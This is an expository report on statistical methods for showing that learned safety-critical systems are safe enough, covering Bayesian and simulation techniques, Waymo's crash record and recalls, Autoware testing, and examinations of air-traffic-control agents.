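A developer usually knows something about a system before it enters service, from its design, simulated tests and earlier models. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the operating record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution (a probability for every possible failure rate), which no engineer can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

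For a record with no failures, the least favourable distribution is easy to find. Let $\theta$ be the engineer's confidence that the rate is no higher than a goal $g$, and let $b$ be the higher rate that the regulator will accept. The worst case puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $g$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than $b$ is at least

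$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-g n}}{\theta\, e^{-g n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-b n}}.$$

The table applies this to cars. The regulator's limit is the death rate with human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the engineer's goal is a tenth of that.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is within the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
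| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence can make the test feasible, but weak prior evidence gives the developer no advantage over the simple bound. The last row also shows a danger, which is that an engineer who is confident enough can skip the road test altogether.

In aviation, nearly all the confidence that a system is safe enough has to come from evidence available before testing. If the limit is one failure per billion hours and an engineer is 90 percent confident that the system is ten times better than that, a million hours without a failure would raise the confidence that it meets the limit from 90 to 90.008 percent. To reach 95 percent after those million hours, the engineer would have to start at 94.996 percent.

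Such a strong prior is hard to justify for a learned system. For ordinary software, reviews and proofs can support the belief that a program has no faults, and Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence of such perfection, not of any particular failure rate. Nobody can claim perfection for a detector known to miss 1 percent of aircraft. The assessor then has to rely on simulated tests and the design of the surrounding system, and the final figure is only as accurate as the assessor's judgement of them.

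Researchers have extended the method to deal with some of its simplifications. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the outcome of one test to affect the chance of failure in the next, which matters when a car drives the same streets every day. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to carry evidence across a software update if there is reason to believe the update was an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with little driving and expands as its clean record grows. A company can justify a small expansion long before it can justify a full launch. By the formula for an uninformed observer, 10 million miles without a crash give a 91 percent chance of getting through the next million without one, but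 only a 9 percent chance of getting through the next 100 million.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

Most encounters between aircraft are harmless, so an ordinary simulation wastes nearly all its time on cases in which nothing happens. Importance sampling makes dangerous cases common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of encounter $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulation. The tester runs $N$ encounters and estimates the failure rate as

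$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $F$ is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not.

If one encounter in a million is a sudden climb into the path of another aircraft, and the system fails in a tenth of these and never otherwise, the true failure rate is one in 10 million encounters. A tester includes a sudden climb in half of all simulated encounters, so each climb gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 contain a sudden climb and about 500 end in failure. The estimate is $500 \times 2 \times 10^{-6} / 10{,}000 = 10^{-7}$, which matches the true rate, with a standard error of about 4 percent. Ordinary simulation would need more than 5 billion runs to be as precise.

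Suppose the simulator's builders left out a hazard. Once in a million encounters, an aircraft reports the wrong altitude, and the system always fails when this happens. The true failure rate is then 11 in 10 million, but the simulator still gives about 1 in 10 million. Increasing the number of runs to a million reduces the standard error to about 0.4 percent but doesn't correct the estimate. The estimate would also be wrong if the builders misjudged how often sudden climbs occur, since $p(x)$ enters the formula directly.

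Developers of aircraft collision avoidance systems estimate $p(x)$ from recorded traffic. Katz and colleagues describe models fitted to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of a model draws the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and another moves them forward step by step. Testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. There may be too little data for new types of aircraft, in which case the model builders have to use expert judgement instead.

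Adaptive stress testing looks for failures instead of estimating how often they happen. A reinforcement learning program controls the simulated surroundings and searches for the most likely sequence of events that makes the system fail. This search favours failures that could plausibly occur in service, whereas the adversaries that beat KataGo could use any legal move, however strange. It produces a list of failures to fix. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have missed some and covers only what the simulator contains.

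Scenario suites are a simpler method, in which testers write a fixed set of situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street or a car cutting in, and record whether the system passes each. Anyone can repeat the tests on a new version, but a developer can also tune the system to pass those particular tests. The pass rate is a poor guide to the accident rate unless the testers know how often each situation occurs on the road.

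### The Michigan assessment of Autoware

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Michigan, combined a scenario suite with importance sampling. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, without knowing how it worked inside. The tests covered city driving at up to 30 miles per hour, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather.

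The suite covered 14 basic skills. For cars cutting in, the team took 11,701 real examples from a public data set and calculated how hard a driver must brake to avoid a crash in each possible case. It then chose 36 cases of low, medium and high risk, with more from the high-risk group. The software attempted each case three times and failed the skill if it had a single collision.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It followed other cars, stopped at red lights and gave way to pedestrians at crossings without a collision. But it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79 percent of tests, and it collided with oncoming cars that strayed into its lane in 71 percent. It also failed the unprotected left turn, where it collided in under 3 percent of tests. Because the team favoured difficult cases, these percentages are not crash rates for normal driving.

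To estimate such a rate, the team simulated about 3,500 laps of the university's test track, with traffic that made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, and corrected for the difference. The estimated rate was about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times that of human drivers in Michigan. Before the test, the team had checked the simulator using only human-like drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the state's records. The mix of crash types was also similar. This check is useful, but the team built the simulator to reproduce real traffic statistics, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

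The laps exposed faults that a fixed list would probably have missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug after the team reported it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because the software ignored traffic lights when predicting other cars' movements.

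The assessment is convincing evidence that this version of Autoware was unfit for public roads, because simulator errors would have to be enormous to explain a thousandfold gap. Such errors matter much more when the car being tested is safer. A simulator that omits hazards that cause one crash per million miles would barely affect Autoware's estimated crash rate, but it would understate the rate of a car as safe as a human driver by a third.

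The test also bypassed Autoware's perception module and gave the software the true positions of everything around the car. Systems of this kind usually rely on neural networks most heavily for perception. The assessment therefore provides a lot of evidence about planning but almost none about whether the car would recognise a mattress, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simulating realistic sensor data remains a challenge. Autoware is also a poor stand-in for the best commercial systems. On the physical track, a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten tests of two skills, including responding to a child-sized dummy crossing the road. Ten tests are a small sample, though. If they were random draws from such situations, a car that failed one in four of them would still have more than a 5 percent chance of passing all ten.

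### Applying the arithmetic to air traffic control

The international target for collisions en route is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Showing that a learned controller met this target would take 600 million flight hours without a collision. The world's jets fly 75 million hours a year, so a single controller handling all of them would need eight years. A country with 2 percent of that traffic would need 400 years. Showing that the controller was no worse than the present rate, one collision per 650 million hours, would take 26 years of worldwide jet traffic.

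A learned controller's record could be free of collisions partly because of other safeguards. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system, reduces the risk of collision about 62-fold when both aircraft carry it and both crews follow its instructions. A controller could therefore create many dangerous conflicts before one ended in a collision.

Regulators can learn faster from near misses than from collisions. Fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is thought to end in a collision, so a rate of at most 5 near misses per 100 million hours would imply that the system meets the collision target. Showing that rate would take 60 million hours without a near miss, or about ten months of world jet traffic. But the one-in-ten figure comes from the encounters that happen today. A learned controller might make fewer but worse mistakes than people, such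 as sending two aircraft to the same altitude, and a larger share of its near misses would then end in collisions.

The developers of ACAS X therefore combined several kinds of test. They estimated risk in simulation and flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check the simulator. A nine-month trial in normal service then showed that some of the alerting and tracking logic needed changes. Equipment in service broadcasts a message whenever it issues an instruction to climb or descend, so analysts can keep comparing real encounters with simulated ones.

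### Checking a simulator against later experience

The strongest evidence that a learned system is safe enough would be a simulator that correctly predicts the rates of rare events before anyone has observed them. A developer could publish the numbers of near misses, minor crashes and injuries it expects from a new software version in a new city, then count how many occur as the fleet drives. If the simulator predicted 10 injury crashes, a count from 4 to 17 would be compatible with the prediction, while 30 would show that something was badly wrong. Correct predictions for several versions and cities, and for increasingly serious events, would give a regulator some reason to trust the predicted death rate, which takes longest to check.

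The totals could still match by luck if the simulator produces too many rear-end crashes but no crashes involving animals in the road. Investigators should therefore check whether the simulator could have produced each real crash. If it could have produced all of the first 40, then by the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, the kinds of crash it can't produce make up at most about 7 percent of the total, with 95 percent confidence. The limit is looser for deaths because there are fewer of them. After three deaths, all in crashes the simulator could have produced, the missing kinds could still account for up to 63 percent of deaths.

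## What self-driving cars show about rare situations

Robotaxis provide the best real-world evidence on rare situations, because thousands of them now drive in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest public record. On city streets, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be over the same distance. But they have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and both problems came back after Waymo issued a fix.

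### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes on roads other than freeways with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

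| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Most of these counts and all the intervals are calculated from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals leave out any error in the figure for human drivers, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty.

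The figure for serious injuries rests on only three crashes. Waymo's earlier figures, which covered 170.7 million miles through December 2025, also imply three. Human drivers would have had about 20 such crashes over the 100 million miles added since then. Some recent cases may be missing, because Waymo counts an injury as serious only after obtaining the police report.

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of the miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and nationally there are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million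 miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its fleet with the national rate of 1.9 crashes would make the fleet look worse than it is.

Waymo raises its figure for the human rate of injury crashes because an estimated 32 percent of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

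Waymo cannot compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. If these drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, the expected number of crashes would be 29 instead of 58, and Waymo's three serious crashes would still be 90 percent fewer. The comparison does not cover snow, which rarely falls in these cities, or freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles to compare and where some of its worst failures have occurred.

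### Outside checks

Since 2021, companies that run automated vehicles have had to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used these reports to check Waymo's record. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Many were trivial, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so the researchers kept only the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

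Driverless Waymo cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Reports on seven further Waymo crashes did not give the severity. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction in the injury crash rate would be 72 percent.

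Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers. The interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the large reduction that Waymo reports from more than five times the mileage.

The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. The IIHS researchers put Waymo's rate of injury crashes there 76 percent below the human rate, and Waymo puts it 90 percent below. The researchers used a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, taken from the whole urban area. Waymo used 6.71, after weighting towards the dense districts where its cars drive and adding unreported crashes. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with, but the advantage is large under both methods.

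Insurance claims are a useful check because they come from people who say they suffered harm, not from Waymo's reports. The study that Jang cites found nine property damage claims against Waymo, compared with about 75 expected for human drivers, and two injury claims, compared with about 25. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. A language model sorted the crash reports into types. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human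 drivers, the two are equally common. A smaller share does not prove a lower rate, but the IIHS figures also suggest one.

Jang also found two weaknesses in the federal data that affect other studies. One is that about half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty. Someone was hurt in 44 percent of the crashes with a passenger in the driverless car, but in only 14 percent of those without. The empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. They cannot explain most of Waymo's overall advantage, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

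The other weakness is that the companies write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the company's text. People who read the same text may make the same mistake. Such mistakes would distort findings about who hit whom more than findings about how often the cars crash.

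### Deaths

The IIHS researchers found no fatal crash in the reports for 2021 to 2024. Human drivers on surface streets in the same cities were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result. But it counts three crashes with a serious injury or death, so between zero and three of them were fatal. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about one chance in 400 of having no fatal crashes over that distance, and a 15 percent chance of having three or fewer.

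The expected figure of six is probably too high, which weakens even the more favourable case. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and people seldom die at low speeds. Waymo also cites its own reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, though the results depend on the simulator. Its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

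### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. By September 2025, Waymo's cars were failing to do this. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report that one had pulled out of a side street and turned left around a stopped bus. The car passed close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

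Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the way.

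The first known case came on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo sent a fix to the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

School districts counted more violations than that. Austin's recorded 19, including one in which a student was still in the road, and Atlanta's recorded six. Five of the Austin cases came after Waymo told the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The totals differ partly because Waymo's filing counts citations, and the police do not issue one for every violation.

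In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell mainly between November 2025 and March 2026. However, schools close for much of the summer, so the period without citations includes many weeks in which the cars met few school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, is also examining the problem.

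### Freeway construction zones

In November 2025, Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. One couple told CBS News that their car sped up through a construction zone while police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

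Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and issued a recall in June. Press reports put the number of recalled vehicles at between 3,800 and 3,900. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the recall report described vehicles entering closed work zones more than a dozen times. Freeway rides resumed in July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding traffic back, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction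 and the corrections Waymo had made after May.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. It said the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injury and described the episodes as largely isolated. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that on 19 November Waymo filed another recall, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them, and that it had no remedy yet.

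Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the summer's fix reduced the problem, because the company has not published how far its cars drove on freeways before and after. If the fix halved incursions per mile while the mileage doubled, the number of incursions would have stayed the same. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported a similar effect for ordinary crashes in Los Angeles, where the total tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile was falling. But a lower rate would not have satisfied the DMV, which wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

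### Floods, a blackout and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been there for four years before a flood exposed it.

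On the same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of floods on faster roads. It did not correct the driving software straight away. In May it suspended service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions were too narrow. Restricting where and when cars can drive works only if forecasts and maps show where the water will be.

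Many self-driving cars in San Francisco shut down during a power cut in December 2025, the kind of fleet-wide event that Koopman and Widen had warned about. Stopping may be safe for one car, but many cars stopping at once can block streets that fire engines and ambulances need.

Waymo has also recalled its software over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. In the collision that led to the recall, the car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November, so there is hardly any evidence yet on whether the update works.

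### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival until October 2023, when it stopped driverless service after one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The IIHS researchers found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in nine of the 41 (22 percent), compared with ten of 64 (16 percent) for Waymo. Chance could easily explain that difference.

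IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate from its 41 crashes, and that Waymo is still the only company that voluntarily publishes its mileage. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had ten reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024. None happened in driverless operation, so they are little help in judging the service it runs now.

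Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all claim to be safer than human drivers, but outsiders can check the claim only for Waymo. Waymo's results are not evidence about the other two, whose cars and software are different. Tesla has only just begun to put its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, on the road, and NHTSA opened an investigation one day after the launch in Austin. Tesla's much longer record with driver assistance doesn't show how safe the Cybercab is, because in those earlier cars a person is supposed to watch the road and take over when needed.

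### How a good average hides repeated failures

A violation that hurts nobody does not appear in a crash rate. The Austin and Atlanta school districts recorded 25 illegal passes between them. If one such pass in a hundred seriously injured a child, 25 passes would add an average of 0.25 serious crashes to Waymo's three, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. The reduction would still be well over 90 percent, although parents would consider a driver who behaved like this dangerous.

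Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low unless its cars could handle most of the difficult situations people face. This argument holds for common dangers, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, which the fleet now meets regularly. It is much weaker for situations that have little effect on the overall crash rate. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles, and not on "a single viral video". The school-bus and freeway failures recurred across cities and over months, so they can't be dismissed as single incidents.

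Stopped school buses aren't rare, either. Buses stop on American streets every school day, so a large fleet must meet them often. They could still be an edge case in Koopman's sense if the training data contained too few of them. But Waymo's explanation is that a software change, rather than missing examples, made its cars worse at handling stopped buses. The cars apparently coped better before August 2025.

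Several of the failures involve a temporary instruction that overrides the usual rule. A school bus's stop arm closes a lane that is normally open, cones replace the lane markings, and an officer's hand signals take precedence over the traffic light. If these failures share one underlying weakness, fixing it could help in all these situations, whereas separate fixes will not cover the next kind of temporary instruction.

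Other failures do not fit this pattern of ignored signals and instructions. Floodwater is a physical hazard, and a driver can see that a flooded road is impassable without being told. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the young pedestrians nearby at drop-off time. The pattern may also partly reflect what people notice, since police and school staff watch for drivers who ignore signals and are unlikely to report a car that made a subtle misjudgment without consequences.

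Because the cars shared software, these weaknesses affected the whole fleet. Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the vehicles in its school-bus and flood recalls were defective. The three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame encountered much the same scene, so once the first had made the mistake, the others were likely to repeat it. Human drivers might copy one another too, but they would not all have acquired the same weakness from one update.

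These cases are also relevant to the heavy-tail model, in which a surprise stays fixed once developers have dealt with it. Waymo's school-bus fix either failed or covered only some of the mistakes its cars make around school buses. Its freeway fix did not prevent a very similar failure four months after rides resumed.

### What caused the failures

Four kinds of explanation are plausible. The learned parts that interpret camera and sensor data may miss something, the logic that chooses an action may be wrong, the map may be out of date, or the company may send its cars into conditions they can't handle. Waymo left the space for the cause blank on the federal recall forms for both the school-bus and flood problems, but the rest of the forms and the press reports rule out some possibilities.

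| Failure | What the public evidence shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Cars slowed or stopped, then drove on to avoid blocking the bus | Why violations continued after the fix |
| Closed freeway lanes | Cars entered closures before and after a fix | Whether perception, maps or decision logic was at fault |
| Flooded roads | Software detected the water and the car only slowed | Whether it misjudged the depth or had no rule to stop |
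| Power cut | Cars shut down | Whether this was the intended response |
| Officer directing traffic | Car followed the officer until its view was blocked | How the software treats an instruction it can no longer see |

The software reacted to both the school buses and the flood, so a failure to detect them is a poor explanation. In the school-bus case, two parts caused the failure together. The existing feature for keeping out of a bus's way became dangerous only after the new prediction method began to give it different results. Waymo has not disclosed whether engineers wrote that feature as a rule or trained it. Developers commonly use neural networks for prediction, so a learned part may have disrupted a hand-written one.

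That possibility raises difficulties for both sides. Anyone who blames a shortage of examples has to explain why the trouble began with an update. They could reply that the new predictor misjudged what buses do while children are boarding, perhaps because it was trained on too few cases, and nothing published contradicts this. Engineers who favour confining learned parts would have to check how each part affects the others, since testing either one alone might have found nothing wrong.

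The freeway failures are harder to diagnose. Press accounts of the June recall describe software that failed to recognise closures, which suggests a perception problem. But an old map that showed the lanes as open could produce the same behaviour, as could logic that gave too little weight to cones the sensors had detected. Company policy also contributed, whichever explanation is right, because Waymo resumed freeway rides in July relying on a fix that proved inadequate. That decision determined how many closures the cars would encounter, though it did not cause them to misread any.

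### What disclosure would settle it

In a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of what an outsider would need to judge how its vehicles handle school buses, including the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped one. That number matters because 25 violations would be a rate of one in 200 over 5,000 encounters, but one in 20,000 over 500,000. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not give the figures, so outsiders cannot compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers as Waymo does for crashes.

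The letter also asks for video of each incident alongside the path the software planned and the movements it predicted for other road users. For a closed freeway lane, such a recording could show which of the main explanations is right. If the cones are missing from the software's representation of the scene, perception failed. If they are present and the planned path runs past them, the fault is in the decision logic or the weight it gave to the map. The letter also requests video of any help from remote staff, who may have approved the manoeuvre.

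Mileage would be the most useful addition to Waymo's crash record. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report it by month, place and whether anyone was supervising the car. If freeway miles were listed separately, outsiders could work out whether the June fix had reduced the rate of incursions. They could also calculate crash rates for Zoox and Tesla.

Waymo could test its account of the school-bus failure by replaying the later incidents through three versions of the software: the one before August 2025, the August release and the fixed one. If only the oldest version keeps the car stopped, the new prediction method is still causing the failure. If the car drives on under all three, the weakness existed before August and the recall fixed only part of it.

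## What automation has achieved in air traffic control

Human controllers still decide how to keep aircraft apart, so no learned system has a record at this task comparable to Waymo's on the roads. Carvell and colleagues report that researchers have tried to automate the task for more than fifty years and that success still seems distant. Learned software has advanced further in flow management, where the FAA extended an AI tool to the whole United States in November 2026.

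### How much each layer is automated

Machines have the most authority in collision avoidance, the last of the three layers of air traffic management. TCAS issues climb instructions to crews without prior approval from a planner or controller. The system's task is narrow enough for engineers to specify completely in hand-written rules.

A controller's task is much harder to specify. A sector may hold a dozen aircraft, and the controller can change the heading, altitude or speed of each one while delivering it to the next sector at an agreed level. Learned models can improve the flight path predictions controllers use while leaving the decisions to them, as in EASA's examples of climb prediction and arrival spacing.

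Machine learning is well suited to predicting flight paths because models can be trained on many past flights whose actual paths are known. An airliner's weight strongly affects how fast it climbs, but a controller's software usually doesn't have that information. A model fitted to radar data can still estimate how a given type of aircraft tends to climb on a given route.

Average error is a poor measure of a model that forecasts aircraft climbs, because a controller also needs to know how wrong a single forecast might be. Suppose the model gives a range of altitudes that should contain the aircraft 90 percent of the time. If the ranges contain only 70 of 100 recorded climbs, they are too narrow. If they contain 99, they are too wide, and controllers who rely on them will leave usable airspace empty. Even a correct 99.9 percent range misses one climb in a thousand, so controllers need procedures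 that stay safe when a forecast is wrong.

### Project Bluebird's model of UK airspace

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned predictor that produces a range of possible paths. The predictor is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The partners have built a digital twin, a computer model that takes in data from a physical system and predicts what that system will do. Their twin covers the en route airspace run from NATS's London Area Control Centre, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet.

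The twin can replay recorded traffic using weather data, controllers' instructions and radar positions six seconds apart. It can also replace the controller with a software agent that issues instructions. The aircraft then no longer follow the recording, and a trajectory predictor calculates how each one responds. The learned predictor combines the physics of flight with a model fitted to data. Researchers can replace it with a faster or more conventional one, depending on what they are testing.

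The twin omits or simplifies some of the most difficult airspace. It represents the busy lower airspace around London's airports only roughly, and it includes military and police aircraft only where they affect civil traffic. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but they have set out the evidence they would need, including how often the predicted ranges contain the real path and whether simulated flights vary as much as real ones. Their argument covers accuracy and realism, and they would need a separate safety argument before anyone used the twin in operations.

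Bluebird also plans what it believes would be the world's first live shadow trial of a sector, in which an agent receives data on real traffic while human controllers handle it. The data link under development runs one way, so the agent's instructions would never reach the aircraft. If the agent chose to turn an aircraft left but the controller told it to climb instead, the traffic would no longer match the agent's plan a minute later. The trial could therefore test an agent's predictions and its first response to each situation, but not the results of a long series of its own decisions.

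### The trainee controllers' examination

Bluebird tests its agents with an adapted version of the exam that ends the five-month Basic course at NATS. Controllers and instructors spent 15 workshops choosing which of the course's objectives to keep. An agent controls traffic in three simulations of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches and writes a report. The instructor grades four competencies:

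- Safety covers keeping aircraft apart and using methods that will continue to do so.
- Controlling covers the choice and timing of instructions.
- Planning covers looking ahead to later conflicts.
- Coordination covers handing aircraft to neighbouring sectors as agreed.

Each grade is on a four-point scale from "fully achieved" to "not achieved". A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. Candidates seldom fail for small isolated errors, but may fail for a repeated fault in technique. The agents send their instructions through a software interface, so the exam doesn't test radio communication. It also doesn't test human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

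Carvell and colleagues examined two agents, Hawk and Falcon, neither of which is a learned system. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying the training materials. Falcon uses optimisation. It represents each aircraft's plan as a list of positions and altitudes, generates many variations and moves towards the ones that score best for safety and efficiency. Both agents took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers had revised the rules.

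| Agent and date of exam | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon passed coordination at the first attempt because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Its routes were efficient but less orderly than the methods NATS teaches would produce, and it scored lower than Hawk for controlling. In January, Hawk failed three times to get an aircraft to its exit level, and one of these failures affected two other sectors. The developers then changed its rules so that it would find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the right level.

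One advantage of written rules, as Hawk's improvement shows, is that a developer can read an examiner's complaint and change the part responsible. However, the second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the exam appears to have used the same three exercises both times and the developers had read detailed reports on Hawk's first attempt. Some of the changes may therefore help less with other traffic.

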